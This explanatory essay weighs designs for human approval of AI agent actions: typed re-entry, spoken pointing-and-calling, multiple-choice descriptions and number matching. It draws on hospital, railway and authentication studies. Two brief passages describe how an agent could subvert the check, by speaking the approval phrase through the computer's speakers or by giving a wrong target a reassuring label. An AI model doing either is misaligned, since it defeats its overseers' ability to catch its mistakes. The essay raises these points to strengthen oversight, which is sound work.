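An agent's software already has the information it needs to ask people to type part of an action before approving it. According to AWS, an application that uses Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents, can receive the function the agent wants to run and its values, and ask a person to approve them with a yes or no. The application could instead ask the person to type one of those values. An unofficial guide to agent approvals by rkalani1 shows a proposed email to a supplier, cancelling a purchase order, with the instruction to type "confirm" to send it. Asking for the recipient's address instead would take little programming and would direct the approver's attention to a detail that could be wrong.

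The recipient is not always the critical detail, though, as with the auditor's file. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues picked an installation dialog partly because the publisher was the only field that could reveal the danger. A person who carefully types an email address may feel they have checked the whole email.

The 23 people who recognised the misspelled publisher and installed anyway are the more worrying result for agents. An approver who types `shop-prod` may well register the name and still allow the deletion, assuming that the agent had a reason or that a backup exists, much as the pilot participants relied on their antivirus software. But the approver has an advantage over someone reviewing games, because they gave the agent its task and often know which database they meant. The two experiments can't show which of these matters more.

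The false refusal results are also hard to apply to agent approvals. People reviewing games lost little by skipping one, so a small annoyance was enough to stop them, while a developer who needs the agent to finish a job has more reason to type the name. Typing stopped few harmless installations of a familiar plugin in Experiment 1, but many more harmless grants of vaguely described "upgraded permissions" in Experiment 2. An approver faced with an obscure but legitimate command may behave more like the people in Experiment 2.

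Designers could consider less demanding alternatives before requiring typing. Another design in Experiment 1 highlighted the publisher's name with an animation and disabled the install option for five seconds. With this design, 30 of 96 people installed the suspicious software and 56 of 94 installed the harmless software, nearly the same rates as with typing. Of those who installed the suspicious software, 14 couldn't identify the publisher, compared with 8 with typing, but this design only required people to wait. Printing the name in yellow on black reduced suspicious installations to 37 of 94, and there was no detectable difference between its overall effect and that of typing.

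An agent's prompt could do the same by highlighting "prod" and keeping the Allow button inactive for a few seconds. However, the comparison comes from people who saw the dialog once. In a third experiment, the same researchers showed people a dialog repeatedly, and typing kept its effect far better than colour alone did.

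## Re-entering details from one's own knowledge

With re-entry, the approver supplies a detail from memory and software checks it. The best evidence on whether this works comes from hospitals, where clinicians order drugs, scans and tests by computer. If a clinician has the wrong patient's record open, even a sensible order goes to the wrong person.

Placing an order for the wrong patient is a slip, like deleting the wrong database. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, cites a review of more than 1,500 wrong-patient orders at one New York hospital, in which only 3.2% involved similar-sounding names. Another study it cites traced more than 80% to frequent switching between patients combined with interruptions. A clinician who stops to answer a question may forget, on returning to the screen, that a different record is now open.

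### Counting orders for the wrong patient

Hospitals used to depend on staff to report these errors, and staff reported few of them. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, counted them automatically with a measure called retract-and-reorder. Software searches the order log for an order that a clinician places for one patient, withdraws within 10 minutes, and places for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. The measure found 5,246 orders in four hospitals in 2009, about 58 per 100,000 orders. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one clinician in six had placed such an order, and one inpatient in 37 had received an order meant for somebody else.

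To check the measure, the researchers telephoned clinicians soon after it flagged them. In 170 of 223 cases (76%), the clinician confirmed ordering for the wrong patient. Similar checks in two other health systems confirmed 81% and 77% of cases, according to the *Measure Worksheet* of the National Quality Forum (NQF), a US organisation that endorses measures of health care quality. So roughly a quarter of the events the measure flags are false alarms.

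A more serious limitation is that the measure counts only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected, on average 78 seconds after placing the order. It misses errors that nobody notices and those that a pharmacist stops. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) cites a study in which pharmacists withdrew nearly half of the mistaken medication orders. The measure's developers argue that near misses and harmful errors have the same causes, so a step that prevents one should prevent the other. But according to NQF (2020), they acknowledged that the link was not fully established.

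This could distort a test of restatement in either direction. A clinician who has just typed a patient's details may feel surer of them and take longer to notice an error, which would lower the count even if the number of errors stayed the same. The step might also prevent errors that nobody would have noticed, and the count would not reflect that benefit.

### A click against re-entry

Between December 2010 and June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. The first group ordered as usual. Clinicians in the second saw an alert with the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm the patient's identity. Clinicians in the third had to enter the patient's initials, sex and age before they could reach the order screen. The clinicians completed 901,776 ordering sessions, and each group placed more than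 a million orders.

| Group | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, relative to ordering as usual | 95% confidence interval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 | 16% |
| Re-entry | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 | 41% |

Because these events are so rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of rates, so clinicians in the re-entry group had about 60 events for every 100 in the group that ordered as usual. (The researchers' 41% reduction presumably comes from the unrounded ratio.) The click might have prevented between 2% and 28% of events, and re-entry between 29% and 50%.

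No other field test comes as close to comparing one-click approval with restatement. Both steps appeared before the clinician could place an order and covered much the same details, but a clinician could click without reading anything. Re-entry prevented more than twice as many events as clicking, with a small gap between the two confidence intervals. Dividing one ratio by the other suggests that clinicians who re-entered the details had about 29% fewer events than those who clicked.

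The false alarms probably make both steps look less effective than they were. Of every 100 events in the group that ordered as usual, about 76 would be real wrong-patient orders and 24 would be false alarms. If re-entry had no effect on the false alarms, the 60 events that remained with re-entry included 36 real errors, 53% fewer than the original 76.

Even so, the check missed almost half of the real errors, which is surprising if clinicians were typing from memory. The check will always stop someone who means to treat a 71-year-old woman and enters her details into a 48-year-old man's record. Most of the clinicians whose errors were missed must therefore have entered details that matched the wrong record. Some may have read the details off the screen. Others may have had the wrong patient in mind after an interruption, or changed records after passing the check.

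### Reading the answer off the screen

A smaller project at St. Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx gives some support to the first explanation. Lombardi and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, describe an alert that required clinicians to enter the patient's initials and year of birth at the start of each ordering session. If the answer didn't match the open record, the clinician could try again, in case of a typing error. After a second mismatch, the clinician could not continue.

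Near misses in the emergency department fell 35% over the eight weeks of the project, from 6.125 a week to 4. The project had no control group, and with only 32 near misses, against 49 expected at the earlier rate, chance could explain much of the difference. The department's share of the health system's near misses also fell, from 37% to 19%. If both falls were as reported, near misses elsewhere rose by more than half, so something other than the alert was changing too. Healthcare Innovation's *St. Barnabas Health System’s Breakthrough Around Wrong-Patient CPOE Medication Errors* (2019) reports a 49% fall across the organisation, but that appears to be the fall in the department's share.

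The project's alert covered about three-quarters of the screen and left the patient's details visible behind it. Lombardi and colleagues suspected that some clinicians copied those details instead of entering them from their own knowledge. The software can't detect this, because the typed characters are the same either way.

But clinicians also told the team that the alert made them realise they had the wrong patient before they typed anything, so they cancelled and opened the right record. In those cases the request for details was enough to make them look, without the software comparing anything. Neither the Bronx project nor the randomised trial shows how much of the benefit came from the comparison and how much from the request itself.

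Lombardi and colleagues report that re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session in the trial. Their own version added 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it. The faster times might reflect quicker recall or more copying. The team also had to fix a fault that stopped clinicians who had misidentified a patient from placing orders for that patient for the whole visit. This kind of false refusal is dangerous in an emergency department.

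### A pause without typing

If part of the benefit comes from stopping to look, a forced wait might provide that part without any typing. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a dialog that clinicians only had to confirm but could not close for 2.5 seconds. According to The Hospitalist, it appeared at the start of every ordering session in five New York emergency departments and showed the patient's full name, birth date and record number.

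Wrong-patient orders initially fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders in NEJM Journal Watch's summary. The researchers still found the reduction when they used hospital inpatients as a comparison group. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% below its original level, so about five-sixths of the initial effect remained. That is encouraging for anyone worried about habituation, but these were teaching hospitals, where trainees come and go, so some of the clinicians who saw the dialog in its second year would have been new to it.

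Clinicians looked at the dialog for an average of 4.2 seconds, or 4.9 seconds when they then reported that they had the wrong patient. The dialog added about two minutes to a shift. Because clinicians had the right patient in nearly all sessions, each prevented event took 1.5 hours of physicians' time.

Clinicians also backed out of about 5 in every 1,000 sessions because they had the wrong patient. That is well above the measured fall of 0.6 per 1,000 orders, though a session can contain several orders. Many of these clinicians might have noticed the error anyway before ordering. The dialog may also have stopped errors that nobody would have corrected, which the retract-and-reorder measure cannot count.

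The 30% is between the 16% for a plain click and the 41% for re-entry, so part of re-entry's advantage over the click may come from the time it takes. The studies can't show whether it does, because Green and colleagues did not randomise anyone and studied only emergency departments, where wrong-patient orders are more common.

Photographs may work about as well as re-entering details, without interrupting anyone. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of such an event when the record included the patient's photograph. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2.6 million orders, also linked photographs to fewer errors, with no added time for clinicians. Both studies were observational, so patients with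 photographs may have differed in other ways. Still, a cue such as "live, 40,000 customers" beside a database's name might have some of the same effect.

### Choosing which details to ask for

Re-entering a detail can only catch errors in that detail. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, examined orders that clinicians in one large health system withdrew within 30 minutes during 2018. Clinicians placed 11,537 of these orders again for a different patient and 112,114 again for the same patient with something else changed, such as the dose or frequency. Entering the patient's initials would not have exposed the errors in the same-patient orders.

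A project by Lambert (2022) supports the same conclusion. Alerts prompted clinicians to record a diagnosis when they prescribed certain drugs without one. Wrong-drug events then declined, but wrong-patient events didn't change significantly. Thinking about why a patient needs a drug apparently helps people notice a wrong drug but does little to help them notice a wrong patient.

The details also have to differ between the targets that people are likely to confuse. Many hospitals used to register newborns under temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Jones". In a before-and-after comparison at a newborn intensive care unit described by NQF, wrong-patient orders fell from 117.2 to 60.2 per 100,000 after re-entry of identifying details was introduced. They fell to 45.6 when the hospital also built the mother's first name into the baby's, as in "Wendysgirl". The same reasoning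 applies to software. If a company has databases called `shop-eu-1` and `shop-eu-2`, asking for the region gives the same answer for both.

### From the patient to the database

A clinician usually has a particular patient in mind before opening any record, so the software can compare the record on the screen with what the clinician independently intended. An approver who told an agent to delete `shop-staging` also has a specific target in mind. After a looser instruction, the approver may have no target in mind and will either guess or look for the name on the screen.

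The effect on the catch rate depends mainly on how often approvers answer from their own knowledge. A simple way to write this is:

```
catch rate = m × s + (1 − m) × c
```

Here *m* is the share of wrong actions for which the approver answers from their own knowledge, *s* is the share of those that the software stops, and *c* is the catch rate when approvers copy instead. As an invented example, let *s* be 95%, since a few people will misremember, and *c* be 23%, the figure from the earlier example of approvers who read a prompt only because they have to. If approvers answer from their own knowledge 70% of the time, the catch rate is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.23, or 73%. If they do so only 20% of the time, it is 37%, even though the screen would look the same.

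Clinicians in the trial also encountered the step far less often than a busy approver would. They averaged 224 ordering sessions each over about half a year, or little more than one a day, though some must have had many more. Anthropic's testers answered 50 or more prompts in a single session. The hospital trial therefore provides little evidence about how people would re-enter details for the fiftieth time in an afternoon.

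Clinicians also choose the record themselves, whereas approvers check a target the agent chose. A clinician who sees the wrong record on the screen knows the slip was their own and has no reason to defend it, but an approver may trust the agent's choice over their own.

### Asking before showing the proposal

A prompt could protect the approver's own answer by asking for it before revealing what the agent has proposed. The software would hold the agent's call, hide the target, and ask:

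```
The agent wants to delete a database.
Which database did you want deleted?   [ shop-staging ]
```

It would then compare the answer with the value in the call:

```
Your answer:        shop-staging
Agent's proposal:   shop-prod
These do not match. Nothing has been deleted.
```

If the database name the approver entered matched the one in the command, the software would show the whole command and ask the approver to allow or refuse it, because a command can name the right database and still contain the wrong operation.

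After a mismatch, the approver knows the agent's answer, so if the prompt lets them try again, they can type `shop-prod` and continue. The Bronx alert allowed another try because people make typing errors, and clinicians could see the right characters behind the alert. An agent's software could instead send the call back and require the agent to make a new proposal. An approver who wanted `shop-prod` deleted would then have to change the instruction, which takes longer but leaves a clear record of the decision.

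Approvers may still be able to find the answer when the command is hidden, because agents often describe their plans as they work. The line above the prompt might read "Next I'll remove `shop-prod`", and an approver who is unsure of the exact name will look there, just as clinicians could look at the patient's details behind the alert. The software would also have to hide the agent's recent messages, and approvers might reasonably object to not seeing the work they are supposed to judge.

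Exact matching can also reject correct answers, because people think of "the staging database" while the call may contain `shop-stg-eu-west-2`. After a rejection, the approver would look up the name and copy it next time. Looser matching might let "shop" match both databases. The team could avoid some of these problems by setting up a short list of familiar labels linked to the real names, but only for targets that people use often. The list would not help with a temporary file that the agent created ten minutes earlier, or with a command that deletes 200 files at once.

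For some tasks it would be easier to have the user name the permitted target when giving the instruction, before the agent has suggested anything. One entry would then cover many actions, and the user would have nothing on the screen to copy. But people often don't know at the start which targets a task will involve. An agent that finds a second database halfway through would have to ask again, and by then the approver may know about it only from the agent.

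## Saying the action aloud

An approver could also say aloud what the agent is about to do instead of typing it. The best-known practice like this is pointing and calling, in which Japanese railway workers point at something they need to check and call out its name and status. Train crews' manuals included the calling from the 1910s, and crews began to add the pointing in the late 1920s, according to *Pointing and Calling*, an account by the former conductor Nishiue Itsuki. Japanese National Railways made pointing part of the rule for calling signals in 1970, and factories, building sites and hospitals have since adopted the method.

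Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare teaches the full version in steps. The worker looks at the object, points at it with an outstretched arm and says what it is. The worker then raises the hand to the ear and pauses to consider whether everything really is in order. If so, the worker brings the hand down towards the object, says "yoshi", roughly "good", and only then acts. IEEE EMBS, an engineering society, gives the example of a driver who sees that a speed limit starts in 500 metres, points at the sign and says "Limit 65 Distance 500".

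Describing the action and judging it are separate steps here, with a pause between them. An approver who says "delete the production database, shop-prod" has only described the action. If the software ran the command as soon as it recognised those words, it would remove the pause in which the approver is supposed to think, so the approver should have to allow or refuse the action in a separate step.

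### The experiment behind the 85% figure

Most accounts of pointing and calling cite the same result, that errors fell by about 85%. The ministry and IEEE EMBS both date it to 1994 and credit Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. It almost certainly comes from the experiment that Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996) published as *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*. *How can psychology contribute to safety?* (Haga, 2017) describes that experiment with the same four conditions and the same count of wrong button presses as the ministry's chart.

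Participants saw coloured circles appear on a screen in random order and pressed the button for each colour as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups that did different things before pressing.

| Before pressing the button | Wrong presses per 100 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 | |
| Said the colour | 1.00 | 58% |
| Pointed at the circle | 0.75 | 68% |
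| Pointed and said the colour | 0.38 | 84% |

The group that did both made significantly fewer errors than each of the others. Haga reports that calling alone was not significantly better than doing nothing, although IEEE EMBS describes the drop in errors as significant. Neither Haga's later account nor the ministry's chart gives the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how precise these error rates are.

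A spoken approval is calling without pointing, the version with the weakest support. Calling alone left 42% of the errors, and pointing alone left 32%. If the two worked independently, doing both would leave about 13%, which is close to the 16% that remained. Each therefore seems to contribute separately, and a designer who uses only speech has no reason to expect an 85% reduction. Having the approver touch the word "prod" on the screen while saying it would restore some of the pointing.

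### Why coloured circles flatter the method

The errors in this experiment were slips, such as seeing a red circle, knowing which button to press and hitting another one in a hurry. Saying "red" reminds participants of the right answer just before they act. An approver who says "delete the production database" has also described the proposed action correctly, but still has to remember that they asked for the staging database.

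With the circles, people also had to make a new choice each time, because any colour could come next. Approvers can give the same answer to nearly every prompt and be right. And a colour is completely visible, while a shell command may run a dangerous script that the approver never sees.

A later experiment came closer to testing whether people catch a rare error. In *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007), 20 students watched a shape appear towards one side of a screen and then another in the middle, and clicked if the two matched. Half of them pointed at each shape, and nobody was allowed to speak. An eye tracker showed that the students who pointed looked directly at the first shape in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the others, and looked at it for longer. In the last of the 60 trials, the first shape was a triangle with a small gap at its tip. Three of the ten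 students who pointed noticed the gap, compared with two of the ten who didn't point.

Haga had expected pointing to help people notice the odd triangle. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. If pointing made more people look and changed nothing else, a noticing rate of 20% would rise only to about 25%. The result still fits the voting experiment, in which a spoken reminder made more people look but did not improve the later steps. The odd triangle was also irrelevant to the students' task, whereas an approver is supposed to look for a wrong target.

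Saying an action aloud may help less with choosing between similar targets than with other parts of a task. In *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果*, a memory study by Takahashi and Haga, 16 students had four seconds to see an instruction that gave a device's name, its model number and a four-digit setting. They either read it silently or pointed at it and read it aloud. After a distracting task, they had to pick the device from 16 that differed only in model number, then enter the setting. Pointing and reading aloud reduced errors in the setting, but the researchers found no such improvement in picking the device. Confusing `shop-staging` with `shop-prod` is more like picking the wrong device than entering the wrong setting. Some students also said afterwards that pointing and reading aloud seemed to interfere with memorising.

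Mismatches are rarer than matches and also harder to judge. In Mitobe's *An experimental study on the difficulty of error detection during drug identification*, participants decided whether a drug name or dose on a screen was the same as one they had just seen. They made more errors and took longer when the two differed. An approver who has said "yes, that's right" fifty times has been practising the easier judgement.

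Pointing and calling seems to still work under some time pressure. In a student thesis, *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, Kajita (2017) found that it still reduced errors in a matching task when people had to hurry. Kajita cautions that the task involved some searching, which pointing may have made easier. In a second experiment, people responded faster under time pressure, possibly because they cut the pointing and calling short.

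### Evidence from real workplaces

There is much less evidence from actual work. In *Correlation between "Pointing and Calling" method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue*, Sudo and Kiyohara (2020) wrote that earlier tests of effectiveness had all used screens or simulated jobs. They asked 30 workers at a pharmaceutical factory to point and call as usual for ten days. After a five-day break, the workers were asked to do it three times as often for another ten days. No errors were recorded in either period.

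That is almost no evidence of whether the method works. The site normally recorded 16 to 18 accidents, incidents and near misses a year, so the researchers could expect fewer than one in any ten working days, however often people pointed. The study also had no comparison group that stopped pointing and calling. Fatigue did rise, by 2.4 points out of 100 for the arms, 2.9 for the eyes and 3.9 for mental tiredness. Mouth fatigue did not rise significantly, which Sudo and Kiyohara attribute partly to the workers being able to speak quietly.

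Nishiue reports that staff on New York's subway now check platform monitors by pointing and speaking, and that this has noticeably reduced errors, but gives no figures. *Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (Shigemori, Sato and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments from the Railway Technical Research Institute on why the method might work, including its effects on gaze and memory. The institute also built training software. *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks* (Shigemori, Sato and Masuda, 2012) found that the software left trainees more convinced that the method is effective, but didn't measure how many errors they went on to make. People who have been taught the method may still not use it. Hamaguchi (2021), in *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, watched 70 tasks that called for it at a construction site and saw it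 in none.

### Who compares the words with the right answer

Soon after starting to work alone as a conductor, Nishiue skipped the call for the departure time and signalled a train to leave one minute early. The driver noticed and didn't move. Nishiue tells the story to show why the call matters, and making the call might well have prevented the error. But the error was caught because the driver also knew when the train was due to leave.

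Pilots routinely repeat air traffic controllers' instructions so that the controllers can catch mistakes. This is called a read-back. Suppose a controller tells a pilot to descend to 5,000 feet, but the pilot hears 4,000 and reads that back. The controller notices the mismatch, corrects the number and listens for the pilot to repeat it correctly.

Speaking doesn't help the pilot discover the error, because someone who has misheard a number will confidently repeat the wrong one. The controller catches it by comparing what the pilot said with the original instruction. If the controller is busy and doesn't listen closely, the aircraft will descend to the wrong altitude even though both people followed the procedure. The procedure is also much weaker against the controller's own errors. If 5,000 feet was the wrong altitude to give, the pilot will read it back correctly, and the mistake will go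 through unless the controller reconsiders on hearing it or the pilot finds it odd.

Pilots read back instructions so that air traffic controllers can catch mistakes. An AI agent's approval prompt is already a read-back, because it shows the agent's proposed action to the user, who knows what they asked for. One-click approval fails when the user doesn't compare the two. Requiring the user to restate the action is like asking the controller to repeat the pilot's read-back. It may make the user pay attention, but it doesn't add another person who knows what the action should be.

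Several parties could check the approver's words, and they would catch different errors.

| Who checks | What they compare the words with | What they can catch | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, after the approver has seen the proposal | The agent's call | An approver who misread the proposal | A wrong call that the approver reads out correctly |
| Software, before the approver has seen the proposal | The agent's call | A wrong target, if the approver remembers the right one | A mistake in what the approver wants |
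| A colleague who knows the task | Their own understanding of it | A wrong target and some bad plans | Anything the colleague also believes or doesn't think about |

In the first row, the software can check that the words match the proposal, but like GitHub's deletion box, it can't check that the proposal matches what the user wanted.

The colleague is the closest equivalent of Nishiue's driver, but two people can miss the same mistake. At the railway company JR East, a lead tester and an assistant check signalling equipment after repairs. Sasaki and two colleagues, in *信号の保全・工事におけるヒューマンエラーの研究*, warned that the lead tester may not notice an assistant's mistake, even though the procedure is designed as a double check. The second person is more useful if they work out the answer for themselves. Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of independent double check on prevention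 of human error*, single out independent double checks as useful for detecting errors. If an agent proposed deleting a database, the colleague would be asked which one to delete before hearing what the agent proposed or what the approver had said. Few teams could do that for more than a handful of actions a day, and someone working alone with an agent has no colleague to ask.

A second language model could also listen, and unlike simple matching software, it could use the whole history of the task. But it could read that history without the approver's help, so listening is useful only when the approver adds something that isn't written down, as a reason might. If the approver says "delete shop-prod, we moved everyone off it last month", the model could check whether customers are still using the database and find that they are. Copying or re-entering the name would not have exposed this mistake.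 The hospital alerts that prompted for a diagnosis were based on a similar idea. It is unclear whether approvers would give honest and specific reasons dozens of times a day.

### Making spoken approval work

*Recognizing pointing and calling in the simulator for train-driver's practice* (Sakaguchi, Kimura and Hayashi, 2013) describes a system built to recognise automatically whether trainees point and call correctly, so that a few instructors can train many people. The simulator's designers know the correct call for each signal because they choose which signals appear, whereas an agent's software has only the agent's proposal to check a restatement against.

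The names agents work with are also much harder to say than "Limit 65". An approver can pronounce `shop-prod`, but `shop-stg-eu-west-2` is awkward and a 14-character identifier is impractical. Familiar labels, such as "the live shop database", would help here as they would with re-entry, but software would have to take them from a trusted list, because an agent that chose its own labels could attach a reassuring one to the wrong target. Some numbers are also easy to confuse when spoken, such as "fifteen" and "fifty". Pilots and controllers avoid this by saying many numbers one digit at a time, and an approver could do the same with an amount of money.

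Speech recognition errors would cause the software to reject some correct restatements. If it misheard 2% of them, to use an invented figure, someone who approved 50 actions in a day would have to repeat about one. That is tolerable, but the rate would be higher for people with accents or speech impairments that the software handles badly, and a few people can't speak at all. They would need another way to approve.

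Designers could reduce these rejections by giving the recogniser the expected phrase, such as "shop prod", but this would weaken the check somewhat, because the recogniser would be more likely to return that phrase even when the approver said something else. It would be safer to transcribe the speech without that hint and then compare the transcript with the call. As with re-entry, exact matching would reject ordinary phrasing, such as "get rid of the old staging copy". Looser matching could confuse two targets, so the software should ask again when a phrase fits more than one.

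The software also needs to identify who is speaking, because an office microphone could pick up a bare "yes" from a nearby conversation. Requiring the approver to name the target makes an accidental approval unlikely, but it doesn't stop a deliberate fake. An agent that can play sound through the computer's speakers could speak the sentence itself. As with typing, the approval has to come through a channel that the agent can't use, such as the approver's phone.

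Speaking reveals the action to anyone within earshot. A manager approving a dismissal letter or a nurse approving a message about a patient's test results can't announce the details in a shared room. Sudo and Kiyohara point out that callers only need to be loud enough to hear themselves, which helps in a factory but not if a microphone has to pick up the voice over background noise. For care homes, where loud calls might disturb residents, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare suggests checking silently by touching the object. An approver could likewise touch the recipient's name on the screen. In the experiment with coloured circles, people who only pointed made slightly fewer errors than those who only spoke, though the difference may well be due to chance.

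Speech makes most sense when the approver is already talking to the agent and can't look at a screen, for example while driving. The agent then has to read its proposal aloud, and a one-word "yes" is the spoken equivalent of one click. Asking the approver to repeat the proposal would mostly test whether they had heard the last sentence. The software could instead use re-entry and ask "Who should this go to?" before reading out the recipient.

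A spoken approval also leaves evidence that a click doesn't. Supervisors value pointing and calling partly for this reason. IEEE EMBS notes that they can easily see whether a worker has checked a signal. A recording would show what the approver said and when, but it may not show whether they thought about the action or just read the sentence off the screen. An employer that keeps voice recordings must also protect them, and a transcript would often be enough. Either one should be stored with the agent's exact call and the text that was on the screen, because an investigator who finds "delete the live shop database" needs to know which database had that label at the time.

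## Choosing the correct description or answering a question about it

When the approver selects a description from a short list, nobody has to type, pronounce or remember an awkward name. For the command that deletes the wrong database, the prompt might look like this:

```
clouddb delete shop-prod --force

What will this command do?
( ) Delete the staging database
( ) Back up the live database
( ) Delete the live database
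( ) Back up the staging database
```

The software builds the correct option from the agent's actual call and checks the approver's choice against it. After choosing correctly, the approver still has to allow or refuse the action.

### How often a guess succeeds

An approver who picks one of four options blindly will be right a quarter of the time. If *r* is the share of approvers who read and understand the command, *k* is the number of options, and everyone else guesses, then:

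```
share who choose correctly = r + (1 − r) / k
```

Suppose 40% of people read the command and the rest guess. With four options, 0.4 + 0.6 / 4 = 55% choose correctly, and more than a quarter of those guessed. With ten options, guessers make up only 13% of the people who choose correctly, but everyone has to look through ten descriptions.

Second attempts make guessing much easier. Someone who guesses among four options and rules out each wrong answer will choose correctly within two attempts half the time, and always within four. As with re-entry, the software should therefore not offer another try after a wrong answer.

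An approver who guesses has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting five prompts right in a row. Any single guess might let a bad action through, but a run of wrong answers could show that the approver has stopped reading.

### Why the wrong options matter

Approvers who don't read the proposed action are more likely to pick the option that sounds like what they asked for than to guess at random. Whether that leads them to the correct answer depends on the other options. In this example, the user wanted to delete the staging database.

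| Options | What the user picks without reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a database; send an email; install a program; change a password | Delete a database | Correct, so the prompt reveals nothing |
| Delete, back up, rename or restore the live database | Delete the live database | Correct, unless the word "live" makes the user look again |
| Delete or back up the staging database; delete or back up the live database | Delete the staging database | Wrong, so the software stops the deletion |

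All three lists have four options, but an inattentive user could choose correctly from the first nearly every time and from the third almost never. The most useful wrong option describes the action the user probably wanted. When the agent has proposed the right action, the answer the user expects is also the correct one, so the third list should cause few false refusals.

To write such a list, the software has to identify which targets people might confuse. It could use the other databases in the same account, or contacts whose names resemble the recipient's.

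Options can also be too subtle. The difference between "delete the database but keep its backups" and "delete the database and its backups" is important, but the command doesn't show which description is correct. Most approvers would have to guess, and some would abandon a legitimate action. It would be better to tell approvers what happens to the backups than to test them on it.

The software could also hide the command and ask the approver to pick the database the user wanted deleted from a list. This is a form of re-entry in which the approver only has to recognise the right name. With four databases listed, an approver who guessed blindly would stop three-quarters of both wrong and legitimate deletions. If a fifth of approvers guessed, the software would hold up 15% of legitimate deletions.

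### Matching codes on two devices

People already do a simple version of this when they connect two devices wirelessly. Both devices display a short number for the user to check, in case someone nearby is trying to connect a different device. *Usability Analysis of Secure Pairing Methods* (Uzun, Karvonen and Asokan, 2007) studied several ways to check, including confirming that two numbers match and selecting the matching number from a group. People found both methods easy to use but thought them less secure, according to *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025).

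The methods differ in what happens when the user doesn't look at the other device:

| Method | What the user does | Chance that a careless user completes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Presses a button to say that the numbers match | 100% |
| Selecting | Picks the other device's number from four | 25% |
| Copying | Types the other device's two-digit number | 1% |

With confirming, a person makes the comparison, while with copying, a device makes it.

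Jubur and colleagues measured how well people check whether two codes match. They had 65 people sign in to a website 24 times each. Each time, the website and a phone both displayed a code of four or six characters, and people were supposed to approve the sign-in on the phone only if the codes matched. The codes differed half the time.

People approved 97.1% of the genuine sign-ins and 49.6% of the attacks, in which the two codes were clearly different. In the researchers' example, one screen shows `L1BO` and the other `JX0E`. Neither the length of the code nor the use of a separate computer significantly changed how many attacks people caught.

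The detection rate was about 50%, and participants seem to have compared the codes about half the time and otherwise pressed Approve. This fits their own accounts, since 41.5% claimed to have checked every time. The researchers describe the rate as close to chance, but people who were guessing would have approved genuine and fraudulent sign-ins equally often.

In an earlier experiment with a plain approval button, people caught 31% of attacks, so displaying a code to compare may have helped, though the two experiments involved different people. An approver at work would probably do worse than these participants, because they knew they could deny suspicious sign-ins and, on average, half the sign-ins they saw were suspicious.

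Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp let two people compare a long number, called a key fingerprint, to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. People accept more false fingerprints as the numbers get longer, though they seldom reject a genuine one of any length. This is another reason for approval prompts to use short, familiar labels.

### Number matching in sign-in prompts

Companies have replaced some one-tap sign-in prompts with number matching, a form of copying in which the user has to type a number from the sign-in screen into their phone. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that an attacker who has stolen a password can send hundreds of one-tap prompts to the owner's phone, and the owner may accept one by accident or to make them stop. Users of Microsoft's Authenticator app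 can't opt out of number matching, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Authenticator push notifications get number matching*.

Microsoft says that number matching prevents accidental approvals. There appears to be no published count of how many it has prevented, but the effect should be large. Someone who gets an attacker's login request at midnight can't see the number on the attacker's screen, so they can't approve the request just by tapping in annoyance.

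Entering the correct number shows only that the number on the sign-in screen reached the person holding the phone. An attacker can set up a fake website that passes the victim's password to the real site and then displays the number the real site returns. When the victim types that number into the phone, the attacker gets in. Jubur and colleagues note that selecting a matching code is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

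For an agent, the computer could show a number beside the proposed action, and the approver could type that number into a phone. This would prevent approvals by a stray tap. If several agents were waiting, it would also make sure that the approver allowed the intended request. But the approver could still type the number without noticing that the request was to delete `shop-prod` instead of `shop-staging`.

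Number matching works against unwanted sign-ins because the account owner didn't start them and doesn't see the number they would have to type. An agent's wrong action usually comes from a task the approver did start, so the number would be on their screen.

### Questions about an AI's plan

A prompt can also ask people to think about an action instead of identifying it. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person reason before continuing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this on plans, which users of Claude Code already reject far more often than single actions. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising council minutes. For each task, an AI had written a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans: a wrong step,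 a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps.

Participants first rated whether the work was ready to use. They then did one of the following before giving a final rating and written feedback:

| Group | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Chose at least one step and said what the AI had assumed, from a list or in their own words |
| What if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed |
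| Both | 59 | Answered both sets of questions |

The questions had no right or wrong answers, so nobody could fail them.

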